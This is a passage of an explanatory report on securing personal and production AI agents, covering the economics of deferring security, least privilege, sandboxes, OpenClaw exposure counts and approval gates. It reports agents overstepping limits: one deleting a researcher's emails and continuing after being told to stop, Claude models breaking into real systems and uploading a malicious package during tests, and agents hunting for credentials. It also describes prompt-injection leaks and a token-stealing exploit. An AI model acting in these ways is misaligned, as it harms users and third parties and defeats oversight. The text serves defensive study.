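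Herley argues that security experts who complain about externalities also create them. Their advice takes up users' time rather than their own, so they give it as if that time had no value. An expert who tells every hobbyist to review every action of every agent is doing this, which helps to explain approval fatigue.

But the calculation changes when the work is done only once. At Herley's 1% risk of losing ten hours, it would take more than three years to recover the twenty minutes spent replacing a key, even if the new key removed the whole risk. At a 10% risk, it would take four months. Nobody has good numbers to show which figure is closer for agents. In the survey Zorz reported, three in four organisations had met at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, but that category is too broad to serve as a victimisation rate. Herley complained of the same shortage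 of data in 2009, and he said that much of the advice was beneficial in itself and that users shouldn't read his paper as encouragement to ignore it.

The more important difference is who bears the loss. Herley's users could ignore phishing partly because banks had promised to cover their losses, and a bank that makes such a promise knows what it is taking on. The customers in the $400 example never agreed to bear any loss. An operator can't apply Herley's conclusion on their behalf, because he weighed a person's effort against that person's own risk.

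Through lawsuits and lost trade, a business seems to bear only part of the losses it causes its customers. Gordon and colleagues studied four American companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. They concluded that such breaches often hurt earnings in the same year and often led to senior executives losing their jobs, but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price. The executives they interviewed about security spending gave little if any thought to externalities. These were large firms, and a startup might not survive a breach like Target's. A private individual whose agent leaks a friend's address book may bear none of the loss.

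### The work will be cheaper or better aimed later

Gordon and Loeb's model and Herley's arithmetic both compare acting with not acting, but the illustrator says only that she will act later. Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn added an argument about timing in 2003 by treating the chance to wait as a "real option", meaning the right, but not the obligation, to make, postpone or abandon an investment.

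Gordon and colleagues retell their example, in which a company is considering hiring security consultants for $1,000,000. The fee is nonrefundable and covers the rest of the year, however late the company signs. The consultants are equally likely to prevent losses of $40,000 or $200,000 a month, and the company will know which after one month.

If it hires the consultants at once, it saves an average of $120,000 a month, or $1,440,000 over the year, for a net gain of $440,000. If it waits a month, there is a 50% chance it will learn that the larger figure is right. In that case it hires them for the remaining eleven months and gains $1,200,000. Otherwise it doesn't hire them and gains nothing. The average gain from waiting is $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $160,000.

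Waiting is the better choice here because it can avoid a bad purchase. If the monthly loss turned out to be only $40,000, hiring at once would have wasted $520,000. In exchange, the company gives up the first month's protection, even if it turns out to have needed it. A rational manager can therefore postpone a security measure that looks worth buying today, and the greater the uncertainty, the more waiting is worth. Operators of agents face a lot of uncertainty, so this is probably the strongest part of the illustrator's case.

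The result depends heavily on what the company learns during the month. If it learned nothing and hired the consultants anyway, it would gain $320,000, which is $120,000 less than if it had hired them immediately. On the same figures, waiting beats hiring at once only if the company has more than a 43% chance of learning the answer in that month. The advantage of waiting would also disappear if the delay pushed the fee above $1,320,000.

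The case for waiting also depends on the company being unable to get its money back. Gordon and colleagues point out that if a firm could recover the full value of an investment, it would have no reason to defer one that otherwise looked attractive. This weakens the case for delaying much of what agent operators postpone, because it is easy to reverse. A year's contract for a monitoring service is hard to undo, but if the illustrator narrows her key's permissions and the agent stops working, she can widen them again in a minute. She also learns from the failure which permission the agent needed, which she might not have found out by leaving the broad key in place.

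Another reason to wait is that better tools may come along. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, criticised the earlier work for ignoring this. They modelled a firm that faces attacks of varying cost while it waits for a security patch that may arrive at any time. The option to invest in the patch is worth more when the patch is more likely to arrive. This reasoning suits agents because the products change quickly, and an operator who builds her own safeguard in March may find it built into the product by June.

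In their model, the firm can also suspend operations while it installs the patch, an option the consultants example leaves out. Greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks strengthens the firm's incentive to do this, so uncertainty can be a reason to delay running an agent as well as a reason to delay securing it. The illustrator has described her choice as securing the agent now or running it unsecured until later. She could also leave it switched off until she has time to secure it, or let it draft invoices without filing them.

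She would probably object that an agent that can't file invoices is hardly worth having. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, gave Zorz much the same explanation for why organisations grant too much access. He said it is hard to specify what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that limit the spread of breaches, so it has an interest in this explanation, and Nandakumara gave no figures for how rarely organisations follow through. But his account does explain why operators can be reluctant to add a control that costs almost nothing to install, since it can make the agent less useful.

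Putting security off may make operators much more productive. PentesterLab's founder, Louis Nyffenegger, wrote in *Need for Speed* (2026) that people who sacrifice the most security often get the biggest boost in productivity, "until they don't". He quoted a statement that nearly all of the 140 employees at Trail of Bits, a leading security consultancy, use Claude Code daily, most of them in "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking for permission. Their choice suggests that the tradeoff isn't simply foolish, but specialists may confine the agent in some other way, and they are better placed than most people to judge what it could damage. Their example is weak support for someone who has turned off the same prompts and done nothing else.

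Nandakumara claims that operators learn what an agent needs by watching it work, so they can aim restrictions better later. This seems right, since the illustrator would learn more about the necessary permissions from a week of real invoices than from an hour of guessing. But Nandakumara also claims that people dislike disrupting a workflow that already works, and the disruption grows with time. In the first week, narrowing the key inconveniences only her. A year later, the agent may have picked up a dozen small jobs that rely on the broad key, and she may not remember them all until they break. The best time to add restrictions is therefore probably soon after the first few weeks of use, when most of the learning is over and few habits have formed.

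Commercial pressure can push that date back. Anderson called the software industry's habit of shipping early and fixing the product by its third version "perfectly rational behaviour" in many markets with strong network effects. In these markets, each new user makes the product more valuable to the others, and the first company to grow may take nearly the whole market. This defence might suit a company racing to establish a platform for agents, but it doesn't suit a dental practice whose agent books appointments, because a rival that automates its calendar a month sooner won't capture the whole market.

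### A warning will come in time

Under the wait-and-see approach, companies usually wait for a breach before investing in security. Gordon and colleagues found that companies increased their security spending immediately and substantially after a major breach. In their clearest case, Target discovered a huge theft of data in December 2013 and then told investors it would accelerate a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled payment cards and card readers.

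This approach relies on the first incident not being catastrophic, as Chronopoulos and colleagues observe. Target was big enough to absorb one. An agent can do most of its damage in the first incident, as it did at PocketOS. A leak can give even less warning, because nothing visibly breaks. The illustrator's agent could follow a planted instruction to send her client list to a stranger and still file her invoices on time.

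A year without a serious incident can be weak evidence that an agent is safe, though operators often take comfort from it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent has a 1% chance of a serious incident each month and another has a 0.1% chance. The first has about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of getting through a year without an incident, and the second about a 99% chance. Because a clean year is likely with either agent, an operator who began by thinking the two equally likely should raise her confidence that she has the safer one only from 50% to about 53%.

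A longer record adds confidence very slowly. To be 95% confident that the monthly risk is below 1%, she would need about 25 years without an incident, and no agent will stay the same for that long. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the risk is constant. An agent becomes a better target as it gains access to more valuable things, so a clean record from the months when it could only read invoices is weak evidence that it will be safe once it can pay them.

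Her best reply is that she is watching for near misses, such as an invoice filed in the wrong folder or an attempt to open something the agent shouldn't, which should happen much more often than disasters. If there were thirty near misses for every serious incident, the more dangerous agent would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one in a year, against roughly 31% for the safer one. A year with no near misses would then be good evidence that she has the safer agent. Watching for near misses is better than counting disasters, and it may be the most useful thing an operator can do while she waits. But she has to be able to see them, and in the survey Zorz reported, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

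She also has to read them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) shows how people can fail to do so. It is a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in the booster rockets had come back from earlier flights with damage that the design did not allow for. Engineers and managers examined the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the damage look more normal, and they gradually came to accept more damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, it happened while people followed their procedures, and it didn't require anyone to hide evidence or knowingly gamble with lives.

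The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He argues that organisations come to trust the output of language models because nothing has gone wrong so far, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Simon Willison has made the same comparison about people who run coding agents without restrictions. On this view, an operator who sees her agent open the wrong folder without doing harm will probably worry less the next time it happens.

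The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because Vaughan studied one disaster in hindsight, and many other organisations must have tolerated oddities without consequence. Some relaxation is also justified, since people do learn which oddities matter, as the experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's study may have done. The shuttle case does show that near misses can accumulate even when skilled engineers inspect the seals after each flight. Many agent operators never carry out an equivalent inspection.

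Operators can get a warning sooner by learning from other people's incidents. Three hundred operators running similar agents would gather 25 years of experience in one month if they compared notes honestly. Gordon and colleagues calculated what such sharing might be worth to the company considering consultants. If reports from similar firms let it predict its monthly losses with 85% accuracy, it could act immediately unless they pointed to small losses. Its expected gain would then be $646,000, compared with $600,000 if it waited a month to see its own losses. Below about 72% accuracy, sharing is no longer better. The figures are hypothetical, and firms are reluctant to publish their failures. But public accounts of agents deleting databases and hunting for credentials already exist, and the illustrator can treat them as her warning.

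### When deferral is reasonable

Deferring security is reasonable when an incident would do little harm, only the operator would be harmed, and the protection would take more effort than it is likely to save. Someone experimenting with an agent on a spare laptop with no accounts on it meets these conditions, even if the work won't get easier later and no warning will come. When other people could lose something, it can still be reasonable to defer a particular control that takes a lot of work and is hard to reverse. The operator must expect to learn something specific by waiting, have set a date or event for the decision, and until then keep the agent away from anything she couldn't restore. There seems to be no good reason to defer a control that can be applied and undone in minutes.

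The claim that a warning will come in time is weak even for a hobbyist, but being wrong about it does little harm while the stakes are low. As a deployment grows, the claim that the operator bears the loss is usually the first to become false. Suppose the illustrator starts filing invoices for friends who share her studio, and each of them would lose $1,000 in an incident. With the figures used earlier, the $400 control becomes worth buying when the fifth friend joins. Her own expected saving is still $80 a year, so if she considers only her own costs, she will see no reason to buy it.

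## Limiting what an agent can reach and how long it runs alone

The illustrator's plan to give her invoicing agent a narrower key follows least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. She could instead keep the broad key and add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to file invoices and leave everything else alone. That would take one minute instead of twenty, and the agent would probably comply nearly every time. But the instruction is least reliable when the agent has misunderstood something or someone is trying to trick it, which is also when she most needs it to work.

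### Why an instruction is not a limit

The model receives its instructions as text alongside whatever the agent has just read, so a sentence planted in an email can override them. The model can also misinterpret its instructions without any attacker, for example by treating a refund as part of filing an invoice.

A limit enforced outside the agent takes effect after the model has produced its output. Suppose the model outputs a refund request. The runtime sends it to the payment service with the illustrator's key, and the service rejects it because the key doesn't cover refunds. The service would reject it whether the request came from confusion, deceptive input or an attempt to be helpful.

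OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a documentation page dated 25 January, gives similar advice to people who run the personal agent on their own machines. It tells them to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage this can do. An incident on the project's first day showed why. A friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in its owner's home folder, and it posted the whole list to a group chat. According to the page, most failures are like this one, in that someone messages the agent and it does what they ask, without any clever hacking.

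Instructions are still necessary, because many rules can't be written as permissions. A payment key has no setting for "refund customers who have a genuine complaint", so that rule has to go in the prompt. But the operator can also have the payment service cap each refund at $50 to limit the loss from any one misjudgement.

An agent may be able to change limits that seem to be outside its control. In the January version of OpenClaw, the settings that restricted the agent's tools were stored on the same computer as the agent. If the operator hadn't set a password or token, any program on that computer could connect to the agent's control service and change those settings. The agent could run any command on the machine, so it could presumably have started such a program itself. A limit the agent can change is not much better than an instruction. The refund cap is safer because changing it requires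 the illustrator's login at the payment service, which her agent doesn't need.

### What each limit stops

Least privilege protects against overeager actions, mistakes, prompt injection and a model's own aims, because it doesn't depend on why the agent acts. An agent with a read-only database key can't delete a record, whatever the reason. But least privilege can't prevent misuse of access that the task needs. If the illustrator's agent has to read her client list and send emails, a planted instruction can make it leak the list by email, even though each permission is justified.

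The January documentation suggests splitting such a job between two agents. One has no tools and summarises untrusted emails or web pages, and the other can act but sees only the summary. This should make an attack harder because the agent that reads the planted text can't act on it, though the summary could still repeat the planted instruction.

Operators also can't grant narrower permissions than a service offers. For example, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, anyone who connects to OpenClaw's control service with its shared token gets full control of the agent, even if they ask for less. An operator therefore can't use the shared token to give a colleague partial access, and the developers recommend running separate copies for people who don't trust each other.

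A sandbox is useful when the operator can't list in advance everything the agent should avoid. OpenClaw's sandbox usually relies on Docker, a program that runs software in isolated "containers". According to OpenClaw's description of its trust boundary, the container by default has no network connection and a system disk the agent can't change, and the agent runs without administrator rights. An agent that searches the container for passwords can find only what the operator put there. If the sandbox had contained only the copied files, the developer who lost about 48,000 originals would probably have kept them, because the pointers to them wouldn't have worked.

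However, a sandbox doesn't protect anything the operator passes into it. If it has network access and contains the key to a live database, the database is exposed even though the laptop is protected. Sandboxes also have flaws, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the feature "not a perfect security boundary". Techzine reported a flaw in OpenClaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let commands escape from the Docker container. The developers fixed it on 29 January 2026, but most of the copies researchers found online were running older versions.

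Network exposure is the extent to which other computers can connect to the agent. A program that listens only on 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address, accepts connections only from the same machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them from every network the machine is attached to, which on a rented server often includes the public internet.

Listening only on loopback keeps out strangers who scan the internet for targets, but it doesn't protect against planted text in the emails and web pages that the agent fetches. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes an attack that worked even on copies of OpenClaw listening only on loopback. When the victim clicked a malicious link, their browser, which was allowed to talk to the agent, sent the agent's token to the attacker. The attacker could then change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands.

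A step limit is the maximum number of actions an agent can take before it stops or hands control back to a person. It mainly guards against errors that build on one another. If each step independently had a 1% chance of going wrong (an invented figure), the chance of at least one error would be about 10% over ten steps (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% over a hundred. If a person checks the work every ten steps and notices an error, at most nine later steps will have relied on it, although errors will be just as frequent. A step limit also caps the bill when an agent gets stuck in a loop.

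Step limits do little to prevent an action that is harmful by itself. A single call wiped PocketOS's live storage, so even a limit of one step would have allowed it. A narrower credential would have blocked the call. Step limits therefore work best on agents whose individual actions are already fairly safe.

### What OpenClaw connects to

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025, and by August 2026 more than 370,000 people had starred (roughly, bookmarked) it on GitHub. According to *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an analysis by the internet-scanning company Censys, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built the agent, which was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it took its present name at the end of January 2026.

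The agent can connect to its owner's email, calendar, smart-home devices and food-delivery accounts. Its developers say it can also run any command on the computer, read and write files, and message anyone once it has access to a chat account. Its settings folder can contain chat logins, keys for other services and transcripts of past conversations. A central program, the "gateway", links the chat apps, the model and the tools, and serves a web page from which the operator controls everything.

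OpenClaw's defaults put few limits on the agent. The agent runs commands directly on the computer without asking for permission, which the documentation calls "intentional UX" (user experience) for an agent with a single trusted operator. The sandbox is optional. These defaults may suit a spare laptop but not a work computer, and the software cannot detect which one it is running on.

The gateway's defaults matter even more, because someone who controls the gateway controls everything behind it.

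### Was the gateway open by default?

Published accounts conflict on whether OpenClaw listened only locally by default. Censys reported that it did. Techzine, drawing on the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, reported that it automatically listened on 0.0.0.0, and a Reddit user quoted by Ma and colleagues complained of the same thing.

The project's documentation of 25 January 2026 gives loopback as the default and warns operators never to expose the gateway on 0.0.0.0 without a password or token. An ordinary installation was therefore very likely closed to outsiders in the week before Censys ran its count.

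Docker installations had a different default. According to OpenClaw (2026), a copy of the Docker instructions dated 19 March, the setup script chose a setting called "lan", which made the gateway listen on every network the container was attached to. It did so because a container has its own loopback address, separate from the computer's, and a browser on the same computer can't reach a gateway that listens only there. The current documentation keeps both defaults, and OpenClaw's *Security* lists the container setting as a deliberate exception to the product's otherwise conservative defaults.

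SecurityScorecard's description therefore fits Docker installations but is wrong about ordinary ones. The Docker instructions are dated about six weeks after its scan, so the script may have worked differently in early February. If it worked the same way, the difference between Docker and ordinary installations would explain most of the disagreement.

An open setting inside a container exposes an agent to the internet only if the operator also connects the container's port to the host computer and outsiders can reach that computer. A home router normally blocks incoming connections, but a rented server often has a public address. According to the *Network exposure* page, Docker sends traffic for these ports through its own rules, so a firewall rule that covers the server's other incoming traffic may not cover the agent.

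Rented servers probably account for many of the exposed agents. Censys found at least 30% of them on Alibaba's cloud service alone, though it cautioned that this could reflect what its scanners detect best. People often rent a server for safety. One Reddit user put OpenClaw on Lightsail, Amazon's cheap server service, "to avoid it having access to my files". That is a sound way to protect the files on a laptop, but it can move the agent from behind a home router to a machine with a public address. There is no sign that this user's gateway was exposed, but limiting what an agent can reach can increase its network exposure, so operators need to check both.

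The project has since made this mistake harder to commit. In January, the setup wizard created a token that anyone connecting had to supply, but operators who skipped the wizard or removed the token didn't have this protection. The current version won't start on anything other than loopback unless authentication is configured. This is better than a warning in the documentation because it also protects operators who never read the warning.

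### Counting the exposed agents

On 31 January 2026, Censys found 21,639 web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after OpenClaw's two earlier names, up from about 1,000 less than a week before. The search would have missed any copy whose control page already carried the name OpenClaw. The figure counts agents that a stranger could find, but most of the pages required a token before a visitor could do anything.

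SecurityScorecard's larger figure appeared on 9 February, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the company found 40,214 copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 internet addresses, so some addresses had more than one. It classed 63% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable and linked 549 copies to earlier breach activity. That link is weak evidence that anyone broke in through OpenClaw, because the breach activity at an address may predate OpenClaw's installation there.

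Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* later reported a count that the security company Bitsight made over nearly two weeks. Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reported a much higher total. CyberDesserts's (2026) *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* gave a later Censys figure and described a sharp fall since February.

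| Source | Date in 2026 | Copies found | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages with one of two earlier names in the title |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Copies observed over the whole period |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's count, at 28,663 addresses |
| Constantinescu | 12 February | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing copies |
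| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Copies that answered a Censys probe that day |

These numbers don't reliably show a trend, because the methods differ. Even Censys identified the software differently for its two figures. The numbers do show that tens of thousands of gateways were visible from the internet within weeks of the product becoming popular, and that many still were at the end of March. What share of all installations this was remains unclear, because a scan can't detect an agent that listens only on loopback.

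SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* concluded that the immediate danger was access and exposed infrastructure, not the agents' autonomy. The company sells security ratings, which gives it a reason to emphasise what it can scan for. The point still seems right, because a stranger who controls an agent's gateway can misuse the agent however well the model behaves.

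### What OpenClaw's users talk about

Ma and colleagues studied what users themselves cared about in the same months. They collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned the agent under any of its names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. A language model picked out 187,479 in which people described using the agent or trying to. It then labelled each one with what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved and whether the writer got what they wanted. The main analysis covers the 73,093 posts that the model could label fully with one of 21 predefined values.

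Of these posts, 52,542 (71.9%) were about whether the agent worked, what it could do by itself or what it cost. The other 20,551 were about what it could reach, whether users could review its actions or who could use it. That last topic is mostly about how hard the agent is to install, so the 20,551 figure overstates the interest in security. Going by the paper's percentages, roughly 7,200 posts, or one in ten of the total, were mainly about what the agent could reach.

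A low share of posts about limiting agents' reach doesn't prove that users neglected to limit it. People post when something annoys or delights them, so they are more likely to write about a surprising bill than a sandbox that works. The labelling is also imperfect. Six people checked 400 posts, but they could see the model's labels, which makes agreement more likely. And the researchers counted posts rather than users, so a few frequent posters could have had a large influence.

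Among the posts about reach that also described a consequence, the most common consequence was exposure to risk (719 of 2,425). In the sample of these that a researcher read closely, people wrote about access they had given the agent rather than damage it had done. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Ma and colleagues concluded that users determined this risk during setup, before the agent had carried out any tasks, by choosing which files, credentials and networks it could touch. The successes they read about in the same group also tended to come from setups where the user had chosen the limits beforehand.

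This conclusion comes from a close reading of 20 posts for each kind of consequence, so it is a plausible interpretation more than a measurement. "Fixed at setup" describes what people did, though the software lets users narrow an agent's access later. The posts instead show users widening it. One user with a working agent planned to give it a phone number and a debit card "with access to capital".

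That makes the first configuration important, since it may be the narrowest the agent ever has. It also complicates the advice to add restrictions after a few weeks, once the operator has seen what the agent needs. An operator can learn the same thing by starting with too little access and adding what the agent lacks, as OpenClaw's January documentation recommends. The advantage is that an operator who loses interest halfway through ends up with an agent that does too little, rather than one that still has more access than it needs.

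### How production teams limit their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* covers the production end of the range. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. It focuses on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

The teams interviewed limited their agents' reach in several ways. One team's agent investigates problems with a live system but can't change it. It writes a bug report, and an engineer decides what to do. The same team put a wrapper between the agent and the system, a simplified set of commands that hides the underlying details. If the wrapper has no command for deleting a database, the agent can't request a deletion. Three other teams let their agents make changes, but only in a sandbox, and each change had to pass rule-based checks before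 it went live.

Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This prevents an obvious leak, because an employee can't use the agent to read a salary file that she couldn't open herself. But it falls short of least privilege, since most employees have far more access than any one task requires. If a manager with access to every salary asks the agent to summarise a web page, an attacker who has planted an instruction on that page can try to use all of the manager's access.

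Teams also limited who could be harmed. They reported releasing agents inside the company first, where mistakes would do less harm and experts could catch them. In the survey, 52% of the agents' users were internal employees and 40% were outside customers. For customer-facing agents, teams set in advance the order of actions and the documents the agent could search, and required a person's approval at critical steps.

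These examples come from one to three teams each, so they show what is practical but are weak evidence of how common it is. There is better data on step limits. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. (The abstract has "at most 10" and the body "fewer than 10".) Research prototypes ran much longer. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox.

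The longest Claude Code runs take more than a hundred actions from one prompt, far more than most of the production teams allowed, although the two studies may count steps differently. The production figures are also more than a year old, and teams may have relaxed their limits as models became able to handle longer tasks.

### Security as a by-product

Production teams got much of their protection as a by-product of trying to make unreliable agents reliable. The interviews don't show that these teams take security seriously while hobbyists don't, since the teams ranked correctness and quality above security. Their reasons for limiting steps were the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning and the time a run takes, none of which is about attackers. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose core technical performance, which includes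 reliability, and 3% chose governance.

Limits adopted for reliability can still protect people from attacks. The engineer who reads the agent's bug report would catch many harmful suggestions whatever their cause, and a read-only agent can't delete a customer's data, whatever the reason for the restriction. But this protection is fragile, because reliability and security don't always require the same limits.

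Suppose a team limits an agent to ten steps because of its mistakes, and a new model makes a tenth as many. If errors are all that matters, the team can raise the limit to a hundred and be no worse off. But an attacker whose planted text gets through now has up to a hundred steps to work with. The new model may also be harder to trick, but the team can't learn that by counting the model's ordinary mistakes. If the team never wrote down that the limit also protects against attacks, it has little reason to notice that raising the limit weakens that protection.

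The contrast between the two groups is probably real but smaller than it looks, because they were studied differently. The production teams, many of them recruited through the researchers' professional contacts, described their own practices, and nobody inspected their systems. The evidence on OpenClaw users comes from their complaints, boasts and requests for help on a public forum, and from outsiders' scans of their gateways. Teams that agree to an interview about a successful agent are probably better organised than most, and a scan of their systems might have found things they didn't mention.

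### When the sandbox isn't there

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where outsiders could have downloaded it.

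Anthropic reasonably criticised the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. But the test was designed not to depend on the models' judgement, because the network was supposed to stop anything that went too far. With that barrier missing, only the models' own caution could stop them, and being told that everything was simulated had given them a reason to be less cautious.

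A company with a great deal of expertise got this limit wrong. The limit was absent, and people went on working as if it were in place, so the incident doesn't show that a clever model can overcome external limits. It does show a risk in relying on a limit that hasn't been checked. An operator who believes her agent is in a sandbox may give it riskier jobs and watch it less closely, so a sandbox that doesn't work can leave her worse off than having none.

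The remedy is to test a limit by trying to break it. Before starting the agent, an operator can open a command line inside the sandbox and try to load an outside web page, which should fail. She should try again after any change to the network, because the change can reconnect the sandbox. The illustrator can test her new key by attempting a small refund with it. Reading the settings is a weaker check, since the Docker firewall problem arises when every setting looks correct. For that problem, OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page includes a command that scans the operator's public address for open ports. The scan takes a few minutes, and if she runs it from outside her network, it shows her roughly what Censys would find.

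## Approval gates

The illustrator can cap refunds at $50, but the payment service can't check whether a refund is fair. Permissions suit actions an agent should always or never be able to take, so for actions it should take only sometimes, she needs an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it. The agent prepares the refund, and the software sends the money only after someone approves it.

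Software outside the model has to hold an agent's actions until a person approves them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". Nothing outside the model enforced that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop.

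### Gates, records and requests

OpenClaw's users complained on Reddit about approval requests, yet they also praised some of the controls they had set up. Ma and colleagues explained this by separating three things that people tend to lump together as human oversight:

- A gate is a boundary the user sets once, which then holds without anyone watching.
- A record lets the user check afterwards what the agent did.
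- A request interrupts a run and waits for the user's answer.

Their "gate" is narrower than an approval gate, which also includes a request that holds up an action. Gates and requests differ mainly in when the user has to get involved. One user kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human". A person still has to approve each message, but the user decided in advance where the agent would stop. A Mac Mini owner, by contrast, suspected a faulty setup because the agent kept asking for permission "to do things I am asking it to do". Another user ran the agent on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, so they kept a browser window open to authorise each step by hand.

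Users accepted gates and records because neither took up their time while the agent was working. They resented requests that reopened a decision they had already made, or that appeared somewhere they couldn't answer. They didn't mind seeing the agent's steps, and one user called a clear view of those steps "a huge sanity saver". Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval stay valid within the scope the user gave it, and that requests arrive through the channel the agent already uses to reach its owner.

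This interpretation rests on about 40 posts and concerns only what users found tolerable, not whether the controls protected them. A control can be tolerable because it never stops anything. Yan measured protection directly in an experiment where 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had a model review the actions for them. The third group wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

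The rule-writers saw an average of 10.9 prompts, against 18 for people asked to approve every action, but they blocked the least overreach. Their rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every action and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision until the agent requested approval. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

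"Ask" was often the sensible choice, though, because three of the four categories included both actions the task required and actions it didn't. A "never spend money" rule would have blocked a purchase the user wanted. The rule-writers also approved overreach more readily than the people who faced a prompt for everything, which is harder to explain. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the three designs differed in too many ways to show the cause. Eighteen actions are also too few to reveal much about fatigue. A category as broad as "spending money" seems a poor basis for a gate, because it doesn't separate the purchases a user requested from the rest.

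### Which steps deserve a gate

Suppose the illustrator's agent now handles more of her accounts. She has twenty clients, and she tells the agent to send this month's invoices, remind the four clients whose payments are late and refund the client who paid twice in March. The table lists each step of the job.

| Step | Gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the job notes, client list and bank records | None | Reading changes nothing, and the agent can't send the data anywhere without passing a later gate |
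| Write twenty draft invoices | None | She can correct or discard a draft |
| Email the invoices and the four reminders | One for the whole batch | She can't unsend an email, and a mistake reaches a client |
| Refund the double payment | One of its own | Money leaves her account, and the agent chose which payment to refund |
| Delete old drafts | None, if the agent wrote them and she can restore them | A mistake costs her a few minutes |
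| Look for another password after a login error | Block it outright | The job never requires this, so there is no decision to make |

If the agent had to ask before every draft, email and refund, it would interrupt her 45 times. With approval gates placed according to each action's consequences, it interrupts her twice, first with a screen listing 24 recipients and amounts, then with one showing the refund beside both of the client's payments.

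Two of the reasons in the table, whether anyone can undo the action and who bears the loss, also appear in the tests for a production deployment. The refund adds a third, whether the user chose the target. Anthropic gives the example of a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The user had authorised a cancellation, but not of that job. Similarly, the illustrator asked for a refund of "the double payment" and left the agent to work out which payment that was.

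Reviewing the emails as a batch saves time and also lets the reviewer judge related actions together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the whole unit to the reviewer. An invoice ten times larger than the rest is easier to spot in a list than in the seventeenth separate prompt. Reviewers may still skim a list of 24, but software can help by marking any amount or address that differs from last month's.

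A gate on an irreversible action has to come before the action. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested several safeguards for coding agents on 682 tasks in which the obvious solution causes harm. One safeguard let each command run and then showed the agent a summary of the changes so that it could undo them. The agent still caused harm in 21.2% of tasks, no better than the 19.7% with no approval. Part of the reason is that some harms, such as a leaked password, cannot be undone.

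Requiring approval only for irreversible actions needn't produce many requests. In Anthropic's autonomy study, about one action in 125 was irreversible. If that rate also held in Claude Code, where each prompt leads to about ten actions, the user would be interrupted roughly once every twelve prompts.

### What people do with approval requests

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier engineering article.

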